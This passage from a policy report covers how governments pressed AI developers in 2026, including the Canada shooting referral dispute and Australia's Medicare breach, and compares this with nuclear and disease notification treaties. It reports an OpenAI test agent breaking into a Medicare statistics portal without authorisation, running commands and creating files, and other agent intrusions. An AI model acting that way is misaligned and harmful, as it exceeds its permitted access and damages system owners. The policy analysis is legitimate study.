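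The prospect of enforcement may have helped ENISA get access, although Anthropic was already sharing the model with selected organisations. ENISA still waited months for the leading models because the United States briefly blocked exports, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The agency has since begun testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

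American pressure has not removed the duties for frontier models. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the delay did not affect the powers that began in August. Weaker enforcement, through slow investigations and small fines, would be harder to detect. The political situation may be changing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, sees a chance to discuss global rules with them.

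Staffing is another constraint. The AI Office has about 145 employees, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that roughly 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. Dagens PS reports that this work will probably need more than 150 people. In a November letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups warned EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

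### DeepSeek and models that nobody can recall

American developers have mostly answered European regulators, but the Chinese company DeepSeek at first denied their authority. When its chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The dispute concerned the EU's data protection law, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

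The Garante called DeepSeek's answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still use the website. Removing the app was the easier step because Apple and Google have much more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 because the company did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. Clearer warnings cost much less than changing how a company collects data or trains a model, so the case is weak evidence of how DeepSeek would respond to a demand for safety tests.

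DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. Arab48 explains that the Act does not exempt open-weight models that carry systemic risk, and under the Commission's guidelines, publishing a model for download counts as placing it on the market. Chinese companies were among those that received requests in August, though the Commission has not named them. But a withdrawal order would not affect copies already downloaded, and a fine would be hard to collect from a developer with no assets in Europe. The EU would have more influence over European companies that build products on the model, and could require them to choose a safer one.

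### One practice for the world or one for Europe

If developers respond to EU law by changing their models or their testing everywhere, other affected states benefit without passing any law. In an earlier dispute in Italy, OpenAI made one change worldwide and limited others to Europe or Italy. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month. Before restoring access, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. But it offered a form for objecting to the use of personal data only to people in Europe, and introduced an age check only in Italy.

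Meta went further in separating Europe from other markets. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not allow people living in the EU or companies based there to use them, because the models could process images. Meta could still offer the same product elsewhere. This is the opposite of the Brussels Effect, though data protection law probably influenced the decision more than the AI Act did.

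There is less evidence about safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework for managing severe risks by the end of 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, so the Act cannot be the reason such frameworks exist. Their disclosures in July 2026 were available to readers everywhere, and private briefings gave the Commission the information only shortly before. After the wiki takeover OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such incidents within weeks. That could become a worldwide practice, but the researchers had already exposed the company, and the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, was soon investigating it as well. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the Act contributed to the promise.

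The rules may also spread through other countries' laws. In July 2025 only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). That September, California passed its own requirement, which generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, so they cannot avoid its law by leaving the European market.

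Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, think few governments besides the EU can enforce such laws abroad, and recommend that smaller countries work through international technical standards. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows recognised standards. International standards organisations usually give each country's standards body one vote, so a small country could influence what American developers must do to sell in Europe. But standards take years to write, and governments would have to find experts to take part.

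Whether a safeguard helps people outside Europe depends largely on where the developer applies it. An incident report to the AI Office may never reach a regulator in Brazil or Kenya. Better containment during testing would protect both countries, because an agent confined to the test environment cannot attack anyone outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to run a secure laboratory for Europe and a less secure one for everyone else. An order from the Commission to improve containment would therefore probably change how either company tests its models worldwide, provided the EU's courts accept that the Act covers testing.

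## Canada and Australia confront OpenAI

The European Union had a law that required OpenAI to answer its questions, but Canada and Australia had no dedicated AI law in 2026. That year, Canada found that OpenAI had not told its authorities about a user's violent messages, and Australia found that the company had not told its authorities about a break-in by one of OpenAI's agents. Both governments complained to the company's leaders and raised the prospect of legislation. OpenAI apologised to both and changed some of its practices, although it had made or begun some of the changes before either government complained.

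### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees reviewed the conversations, which included references to gun violence, and the company banned the user. Its rule was to contact the police only about an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, and it decided that this account did not meet that standard.

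On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI reported the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that the company had known about the messages for months (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*).

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the killings could have been prevented, but that is hard to know. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and Bruno (2026) warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that one more report would have stopped the attack.

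Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met its representatives on 24 February. The company brought no concrete proposals, according to Global News' *Minister 'disappointed' in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026). Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if OpenAI did not do so very quickly.

The ministers had little else to threaten OpenAI with. Canadian privacy law allows but does not require a company to tell the police about a risk of significant harm. A bill that would have required AI companies to watch for misuse had died in parliament in 2025. OpenAI also had no office in Canada, and the country's privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies without one are difficult to investigate.

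### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI replied by letter on 26 February, two days after the meeting. It told the ministers that under its current rules it would refer the banned account to the police. It had loosened those rules "several months ago" so that reviewers could refer a user who might be about to commit an attack, even if the user had not discussed its target, means and timing. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date of the change.

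The company also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban. It had a system for catching banned users who return, but found this account only after police had named her.

Solomon complained the next day that the letter contained no detailed plan, according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He then held a video call on 4 March with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* describes the outcome, much of which repeated the letter:

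| Measure | When OpenAI adopted or promised it | What remained open after the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refer users who have not stated a target, means and timing | Months before the ministers' meeting | The exact date and how reviewers apply the rule |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Letter of 26 February | |
| Guide users in distress to local support | Letter of 26 February | |
| Better detection of banned users who return | Letter of 26 February | Whether it works; OpenAI was to send a report |
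| Review old cases under the new rule | Call of 4 March, according to Solomon | OpenAI did not confirm that it had agreed |
| Involve Canadian experts in high-risk cases | Call of 4 March | OpenAI agreed only to assess how it could do so |

OpenAI had already loosened its referral rule, the most important change, before the ministers made their threat, so the threat cannot have caused it. If the company's dates are right, it probably loosened the rule before the shooting too. But it apparently did not review the accounts it had banned under the old rule, including Van Rootselaar's. Solomon's request for a review of old cases addressed this gap and may have been his most useful request.

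The threat does seem to have produced the other promises, since OpenAI brought none to Ottawa and sent a list two days later. The promises were easy to make, and Canada had no power to check them. Solomon planned to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's report on repeat offenders, but the institute would only advise his office. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, told Osman that regulation should ensure compliance, and that using the threat of it to encourage self-regulation was "the wrong approach".

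### Should a chatbot company call the police?

Eby wanted a national threshold above which every AI company would have to report a user or face penalties. Michael Geist, who teaches privacy law at the University of Ottawa, opposed this. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argued that lower thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. He also expected the same standard to spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write.

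Geist developed the comparison with private messages in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). An earlier Canadian bill on harmful content had exempted private messaging and had not required companies to search for most kinds of harmful material. He thought chatbot conversations belonged with the exempt messages because normally only the user and the company see them.

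Arithmetic supports his worry about innocent people. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. If reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in every 10,000 other users, the police receive nine useful reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the mistaken reports, but reviewers would miss more of the attackers.

The technology commentator Amber Mac replied that a chatbot is unlike email because companies design it to be agreeable and persuasive, which could be deadly with the wrong user. This is a good reason to regulate what a chatbot tells people, but it is less relevant to when a company should call the police. A more direct reply is that the surveillance Geist fears already exists. OpenAI monitors conversations and refers some users to the police, and it alone decides how to act on what it finds.

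Geist accepts part of this. He would make companies publish their rules for referring users and the number of referrals they make each year. If the companies' own standards were too strict, he would have the government set common ones. Publication would let outsiders judge the rules, although it would not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025.

### The law that followed

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill is best known for its proposed ban on social media for children under 16, but it also covers chatbots. Companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a procedure for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties.

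The bill's approach to police referrals is closer to Geist's position than to Eby's. Companies would have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). This appears to let companies choose their own criteria. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

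The bill also applies only to chatbots that the public in Canada can use. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concludes that an assistant restricted to an organisation's own staff would probably fall outside it. A model that OpenAI was still testing internally would therefore probably fall outside it too.

None of this is in force. Officials expected the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. The regulator would then be in place at the end of 2028, almost three years after the shooting. A parliamentary committee began hearings in November, where the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

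British Columbia, meanwhile, sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have warned the police. By suing in OpenAI's home state, the province avoids the need to enforce a Canadian judgment abroad. It still has to show that the company had a legal duty to warn the police, and no court has yet ruled on that.

### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Australia's dispute concerned a model that OpenAI had never released. In an internal company test in June 2026, an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

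The agent found that it could send commands to the portal's server through the public page for requesting reports, without a password. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held national totals and no patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The government was much more concerned about how long it had taken to find out:

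| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Agent enters the portal | |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which runs the portal | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber agency | 5 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 4 |
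| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports the complaint that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it then took another 30 to notify Australia. It discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in in July led it to search the records of billions of test and training runs. Services Australia had not noticed the breach either. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

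OpenAI knew for the next 30 days but did not tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had since learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete.

A five-day deadline, like the one for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code of practice, could have cut the 30 days to five, but it would not have shortened the other 54 days of the delay. To shorten those, OpenAI would have to monitor its agents while they work, or website owners would have to get better at spotting intruders.

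The email caused further delay. OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own software, but it described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to an address where members of the public, such as researchers, report security flaws. It sent the email at 2.42 in the morning, and staff at Services Australia first saw it about a day and a half later, on a Friday afternoon. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. An emergency contact agreed in advance, like the one Canada obtained for police referrals, might have saved most of that time.

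### OpenAI's apology and its new practices

Albanese complained directly to Altman before announcing the breach. Altman admitted that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The company apologised publicly on 29 September, and Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October, which Altman declined to attend.

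Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company would add monitoring during the training of new models and was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents and confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

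He also said that OpenAI now devoted a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to making its models behave as intended, a substantial increase. Unlike any of OpenAI's promises to Canada, these changes affect how it develops its models.

Australia cannot take credit for all of the changes. The search of old records began before Australia knew anything, and by October OpenAI was also answering questions from the European Commission and American authorities. The promise of immediate notice is easier to trace to Australia, because Kwon presented it as a lesson from the delay there. OpenAI also postponed the launch of a new model on safety grounds a few days after Albanese's announcement, but nothing on record connects the two. Australia has no independent way to confirm any of the changes.

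### No police investigation, and a law planned for 2027

Albanese said in September that the government would take advice on whether to refer OpenAI to the federal police. By early November the police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The police saw no need for further action at that stage.

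Some experts had called for a prosecution. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Cyprus Mail (2026) that policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. A prosecution would be difficult in Australia because the main offence requires that a person intend to obtain the data and know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on health spending and learned of the break-in weeks later.

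A rapid review by government agencies recommended that the government consider getting round this with a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing. Liability under Singapore's amended haze law also depends on whether a company took reasonable precautions.

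The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November and announced a planned law the same day. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
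- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish a safety framework and follow it
- adapt as the rules change

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". It plans to bring the law to parliament in 2027.

This plan predated the breach. In December 2025 the government abandoned its earlier proposal for mandatory AI rules, according to Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?*. It changed course and promised national standards in July 2026, two months before it learned about the portal. The breach strengthened the case for the plan by giving the government a local example of why companies should have to report incidents.

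As in the EU, fear of punishment could discourage companies from reporting incidents. The review recommended exploring limits on how authorities can use what a company discloses. The government accepted that recommendation but left it out of its announcement of the new law. Such limits would have to be narrow, or a reckless company could avoid punishment by confessing early.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

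Two other governments, Indonesia's and Malaysia's, cut off access to Grok first and negotiated afterwards. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the New Year of 2026, users were asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, which it then posted publicly. Malaysia's regulator sent X and xAI notices demanding better safeguards, and thought their replies relied too heavily on users to report the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.

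X had already limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also blocked the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X told it about the new safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its commitments.

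The blocks lasted two to three weeks, and anyone with a virtual private network could get round them. They probably added to the pressure on xAI, but Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations in the same week, so it is unclear which government's actions led the company to announce changes. Those changes were filters on a finished product, and Reuters reporters still got sexualised images of people from Grok afterwards.

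### Why OpenAI listened

Canada had a poor record of following through on plans to regulate. Its earlier bills on AI and online harms had both died, and Solomon had spoken against too much regulation. The shooting made the threat to regulate more plausible, because public anger was intense and the opposition Conservatives offered to work with the government on AI policy. Australia had a better record, having already banned children under 16 from social media despite criticism from the companies and from Washington.

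OpenAI also wanted things that both governments could make harder to get. It was planning a Canadian office, and its staff discussed the plan with a British Columbia official the day after the shooting. Australia hopes to attract AI companies to train models there, and Albanese has warned that these companies will lack community support without what he calls "social licence". But a government that wants a company's investment also has a reason to be lenient. Australia argues that having models trained there would give it more access to developers and more influence over them. It would certainly give Australia the legal authority over development that a home state normally has.

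Another reason OpenAI responded quickly is that neither government asked for much. A police contact, an apology and a faster email were minor concessions compared with delaying a model. The added monitoring and computing power were more expensive, but OpenAI needed them anyway to stop its agents breaking into other companies' systems. Neither case shows whether such pressure could make a developer give up something it wanted to keep.

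Australia's planned law might provide that test. Its duties would apply to any frontier company operating in the country and cover every stage of development, so Australia would not have to argue, as the EU does, about whether an unreleased model is on its market. An escaped test agent could put a company in breach even if no Australian could buy the model. If the company refused to comply, Australia's strongest remedy would be to bar it from operating there, which would do some harm to Australian users.

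## Chernobyl and the duty to warn other countries

Australia learned about the break-in at its Medicare portal only because OpenAI sent an email. Since 1986, a treaty has required governments to warn one another about nuclear accidents. They adopted it after the Soviet Union took almost three days to announce the explosion at Chernobyl. The treaty has worked less well when a government preferred to say nothing, leaving scientists abroad to rely on their own instruments.

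### How Sweden found out

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. About 55 hours later, on the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station on Sweden's east coast set off the monitors that check people for radioactivity. The ground outside was contaminated too, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*.

The managers at first suspected their own plant. They sent about 800 people away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, while officials found raised radiation levels elsewhere in Sweden and heard of similar readings in Finland. The National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) records that Swedish safety officials first heard from Forsmark at around 10 a.m. Defence researchers soon ruled out a nuclear weapons test, and weather data showed that the wind had come from the east. Swedish diplomats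 asked officials in Moscow whether there had been an accident, and the officials denied knowing of one.

The Soviet news agency TASS announced the accident at 9 p.m. Moscow time that day, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Its statement of a few sentences, quoted by UPI (1986), said that a reactor was damaged and victims were receiving aid, but did not say when the accident had happened or how much radiation had escaped. The White House said the Soviet Union had apparently not told the United States about the accident through diplomatic channels.

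The delay left neighbouring countries less time to protect people. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children who drink contaminated milk. Taking ordinary iodine blocks this uptake, but it works best before the cloud arrives or within a few hours. The cloud reached Poland during the night of 27 April, and the Polish government began handing out iodine on the evening of 29 April, eventually to about 18 million people. A prompt Soviet warning would have given Poland more than a day to prepare. Even a warning on the first morning would not have prevented the fallout, which forced Swedish reindeer herders to throw away most of their meat the following season.

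### What the 1986 convention requires

Five months after the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty came into force on 27 October 1986. It deals only with accidents, whereas the Espoo Convention deals with consultation before anyone builds a plant.

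Article 1 covers reactors "wherever located", fuel and waste facilities, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel, and radioactive materials used in medicine, industry, research and spacecraft. A government must give warning of private operators' accidents as well as its own. But the duty applies only if radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state.

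The convention gives no figure for this threshold and does not specify who decides whether an accident meets it. In practice the home state decides, because it is the first to know what happened. A government that wants to stay silent can therefore claim the release was too small to matter abroad.

If an accident does qualify, Article 2 requires the home state to notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", which is not a fixed number of hours. It must give the nature, time and place of the accident. More detailed information must follow promptly under Article 5, as far as the home state has it:

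- the facility involved, the likely cause and how the accident may develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- radiation measurements and the predicted behaviour of the release
- protective measures outside the site

The home state can mark this information as confidential. Under Article 6, it must answer an affected state's further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable.

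The IAEA's main task is to pass on warnings. Each government must name a contact point that is available at all times, and the agency keeps the list. Services Australia and OpenAI had no such arrangement. Under Article 8, the agency can also advise a country without nuclear activities on monitoring for radiation if its neighbour has a nuclear programme and has not joined the convention. But the agency has no power to declare that an accident has happened or inspect the site.

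Article 3 says that states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The wording was a compromise over nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, declared in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

The convention has no penalties. A dispute that lasts more than a year can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

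### Fukushima

Japan notified the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but later updates were not always prompt. Within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said he needed faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to ask for it.

In April the plant's operator released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for water that was far more radioactive. South Korea complained that Japan had not told it in advance, and the Japanese government later admitted that it had not always given neighbouring countries sufficient notice.

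The Fukushima accident did little to test a government's willingness to report, because the world was watching the plant on television. It was a harder test of the duty to supply data, because the operator had lost power to many of its instruments and the convention requires a government to share only what it knows.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In the autumn of 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air. No government has ever reported the accident that released it. The fullest reconstruction is by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, published in 2019:

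| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 25–26 September 2017 | Probable release, judging from the winds |
| 2 October | An Italian laboratory alerts colleagues abroad; Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories report ruthenium the same day |
| 7 October | IAEA asks 43 European members for measurements and possible sources |
| 9 October | Authorities in two Russian regions in the Urals rule out a release there |
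| 21 November | Russia's weather service says it measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September; the Mayak nuclear complex there denies being the source |
| 23 November | IAEA says no member has declared an accident |
| 8 December | Russian officials suggest that the ruthenium came from a satellite burning up |
| April 2018 | An international commission set up by a Russian institute ends without agreeing on the source |

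The highest reading, in Romania, was a harmless 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one radioactive decay every six seconds. But the cloud covered most of Europe, and the researchers estimated the total release at 250 trillion becquerels, compared with about 0.5 trillion becquerels of the same substance from an explosion at a Siberian reprocessing plant in 1993.

The researchers worked out the source by elimination. A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters held only ruthenium, which pointed to a plant that reprocesses used fuel. They also found traces of ruthenium-103, which decays so much faster than ruthenium-106 that the ratio of the first to the second falls by half about every 44 days. From that ratio, they calculated that the fuel had left a reactor only about a year and a half earlier, whereas Western plants normally wait at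 least four years before reprocessing.

A station on an Austrian mountain recorded less than a twentieth of the ruthenium level in the valley town of Klagenfurt, whereas a burning satellite would have left more ruthenium high in the atmosphere than near the ground. The ruthenium-103 would also have decayed long before a satellite came down. Because an Italian physics experiment needed a strong radioactive source made from unusually fresh fuel, the researchers suggest that a failed attempt to make it caused the release. The winds that reached Romania had passed close to Mayak, which can reprocess such fuel.

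The evidence against Mayak is strong but circumstantial. A French non-governmental organisation took eight soil samples around the complex, all at least 16 kilometres away, and found unusual ruthenium in only one. European regulators placed the source between the Volga and the Urals and asked Russia about taking measurements on site, but received no positive answer, according to a notice by their group, ENSREG (*2017*). *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) later found that the ruthenium was consistent with civilian fuel. This matters because the 1986 convention clearly covers civilian reprocessing.

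Even if Mayak was the source, Russia might not have broken the convention. The levels abroad were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release never had safety significance for another state. The counterargument is that the convention also covers releases that *may* be significant, and nobody at the plant could have been sure on the first day where such a large release would go.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

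On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian weapons test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed seven people, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that analysts concluded Russia had been testing a missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, and that a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm this.

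When the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia replied that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level. The first argument is weak if the missile did contain a reactor, since Article 1 covers any reactor and does not mention peaceful use. The second is stronger, because Russia had no duty to report if no significant radiation could have reached another country. It could still have reported voluntarily under Article 3.

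Russia also hosts seven radiation detectors in the network that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. Some stopped sending data two days after the explosion, and by 13 August only two were still transmitting. Russian officials first blamed communication problems, then said sending the data was voluntary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, two of the silent stations had resumed by 20 August and were sending the missing data. This makes permanent concealment less likely, but a delay alone could have kept foreign analysts from studying the weapon while the evidence was fresh.

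### What the monitoring stations added

Independent stations can detect a release without anyone's permission. The Italian laboratory sent its 2017 alert through the Ring of Five, an informal network that scientists from five northern European countries founded in the mid-1980s. The network now links laboratories in 22 countries. Its members did not have to wait for their foreign ministries to accuse anyone. They supplied evidence of when and roughly where the release happened, how large it was, and which official explanations were false. The 1986 convention had produced no such evidence because it relies on the home state to give notice.

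But the network was too slow to give a useful warning. Most of its laboratories change their air filters once a week, so the alert came six or seven days after the probable release. Networks that measure radiation continuously would detect a dangerous cloud sooner, but only once it arrived. A notice from Mayak on the first day could have reached Romania before the ruthenium did.

Distant instruments also cannot establish everything. One seismic station and three that detect low-frequency sound recorded the blast at Nyonoksa, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. Their data could show that something had exploded but not what it was. Analysts needed radiation data to identify it, and the nearest radiation stations were on Russian soil.

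### A 24-hour rule for disease

The *International Health Regulations*, which bind nearly every country, create a similar duty to report outbreaks. Governments revised them in 2005, two years after China's slow reporting of SARS, a deadly lung disease. The table compares the WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), as they stood when COVID-19 appeared, with the nuclear convention:

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
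| --- | --- | --- |
| When a state must report | A release could matter for safety abroad | An event meets two of four criteria |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| Reports from other sources | No provision | World Health Organization (WHO) may use them and ask the government to verify them |
| If the government refuses to cooperate | No provision | WHO may share what it knows with other states if the danger is great enough |
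| Penalty | None | None |

The four criteria are a serious effect on public health, an unusual event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. They leave less room for argument than the nuclear threshold, since unusual events with a risk of spread qualify before anyone knows how serious they are. The 24-hour deadline begins only after the national authorities have assessed the event, and they have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent one. A government could therefore comply and still take longer than the Soviet Union did in 1986.

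WHO's right to use unofficial reports is the bigger improvement. Its staff and software search news and social media for signs of disease, and doctors and other governments can contact it directly. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that a government has less reason to hide an outbreak if it expects WHO to hear of it anyway.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

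This part of the system worked at the end of 2019. On 30 December the health authorities in Wuhan, a city in central China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The next day WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about media reports, an online disease bulletin published a translated news story, and WHO's office in China saw a public statement by the Wuhan authorities. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government.

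WHO asked China for verification on 3 January and received information on 44 cases that day. It alerted every government on 5 January. But outsiders then needed information that only people in Wuhan had. A Chinese laboratory had sequenced almost all of the virus's genome by 2 January, but no complete sequence was public until 11 January. WHO's experts needed permission to visit and did not reach Wuhan until 20 January, the day Chinese experts confirmed publicly that the virus was spreading between people.

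WHO had warned that the virus might be spreading between people, but the panel thought it should have told countries to assume so until evidence showed otherwise. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. Most governments still did little until March, and the panel called February "a lost month". An earlier warning would have helped only if governments had acted on it.

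An international panel on pandemic preparedness wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law, objected that even these powers would not let WHO enforce compliance, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*.

Governments agreed to less in their amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). The amendments kept the 24-hour rule and added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency" (World Health Assembly, *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies*, 2024). They did not give WHO the right to inspect sites without consent. The United States and a few other countries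 rejected the amendments, mainly to assert control over their own health policy, according to the South Centre (2025).

### Why governments stay silent

Reporting can be expensive. During the SARS outbreak, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Officials also fear blame. A plant manager or city official who reports trouble may lose their job, so even the national government may not learn the truth. Secrecy was probably the main motive for withholding information at Nyonoksa, where details of the accident would have revealed something about a new weapon.

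Suppose, for example, that reporting an outbreak will cost a country 10 in lost trade. If it hides the outbreak and others find out, it loses that 10 plus another 5 because nobody trusts it. The expected cost of hiding is 15 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so reporting is cheaper only when that chance is above two in three. If a report also brings help worth 4, the net cost of reporting falls to 6, and reporting is cheaper when the chance of discovery is above 40%.

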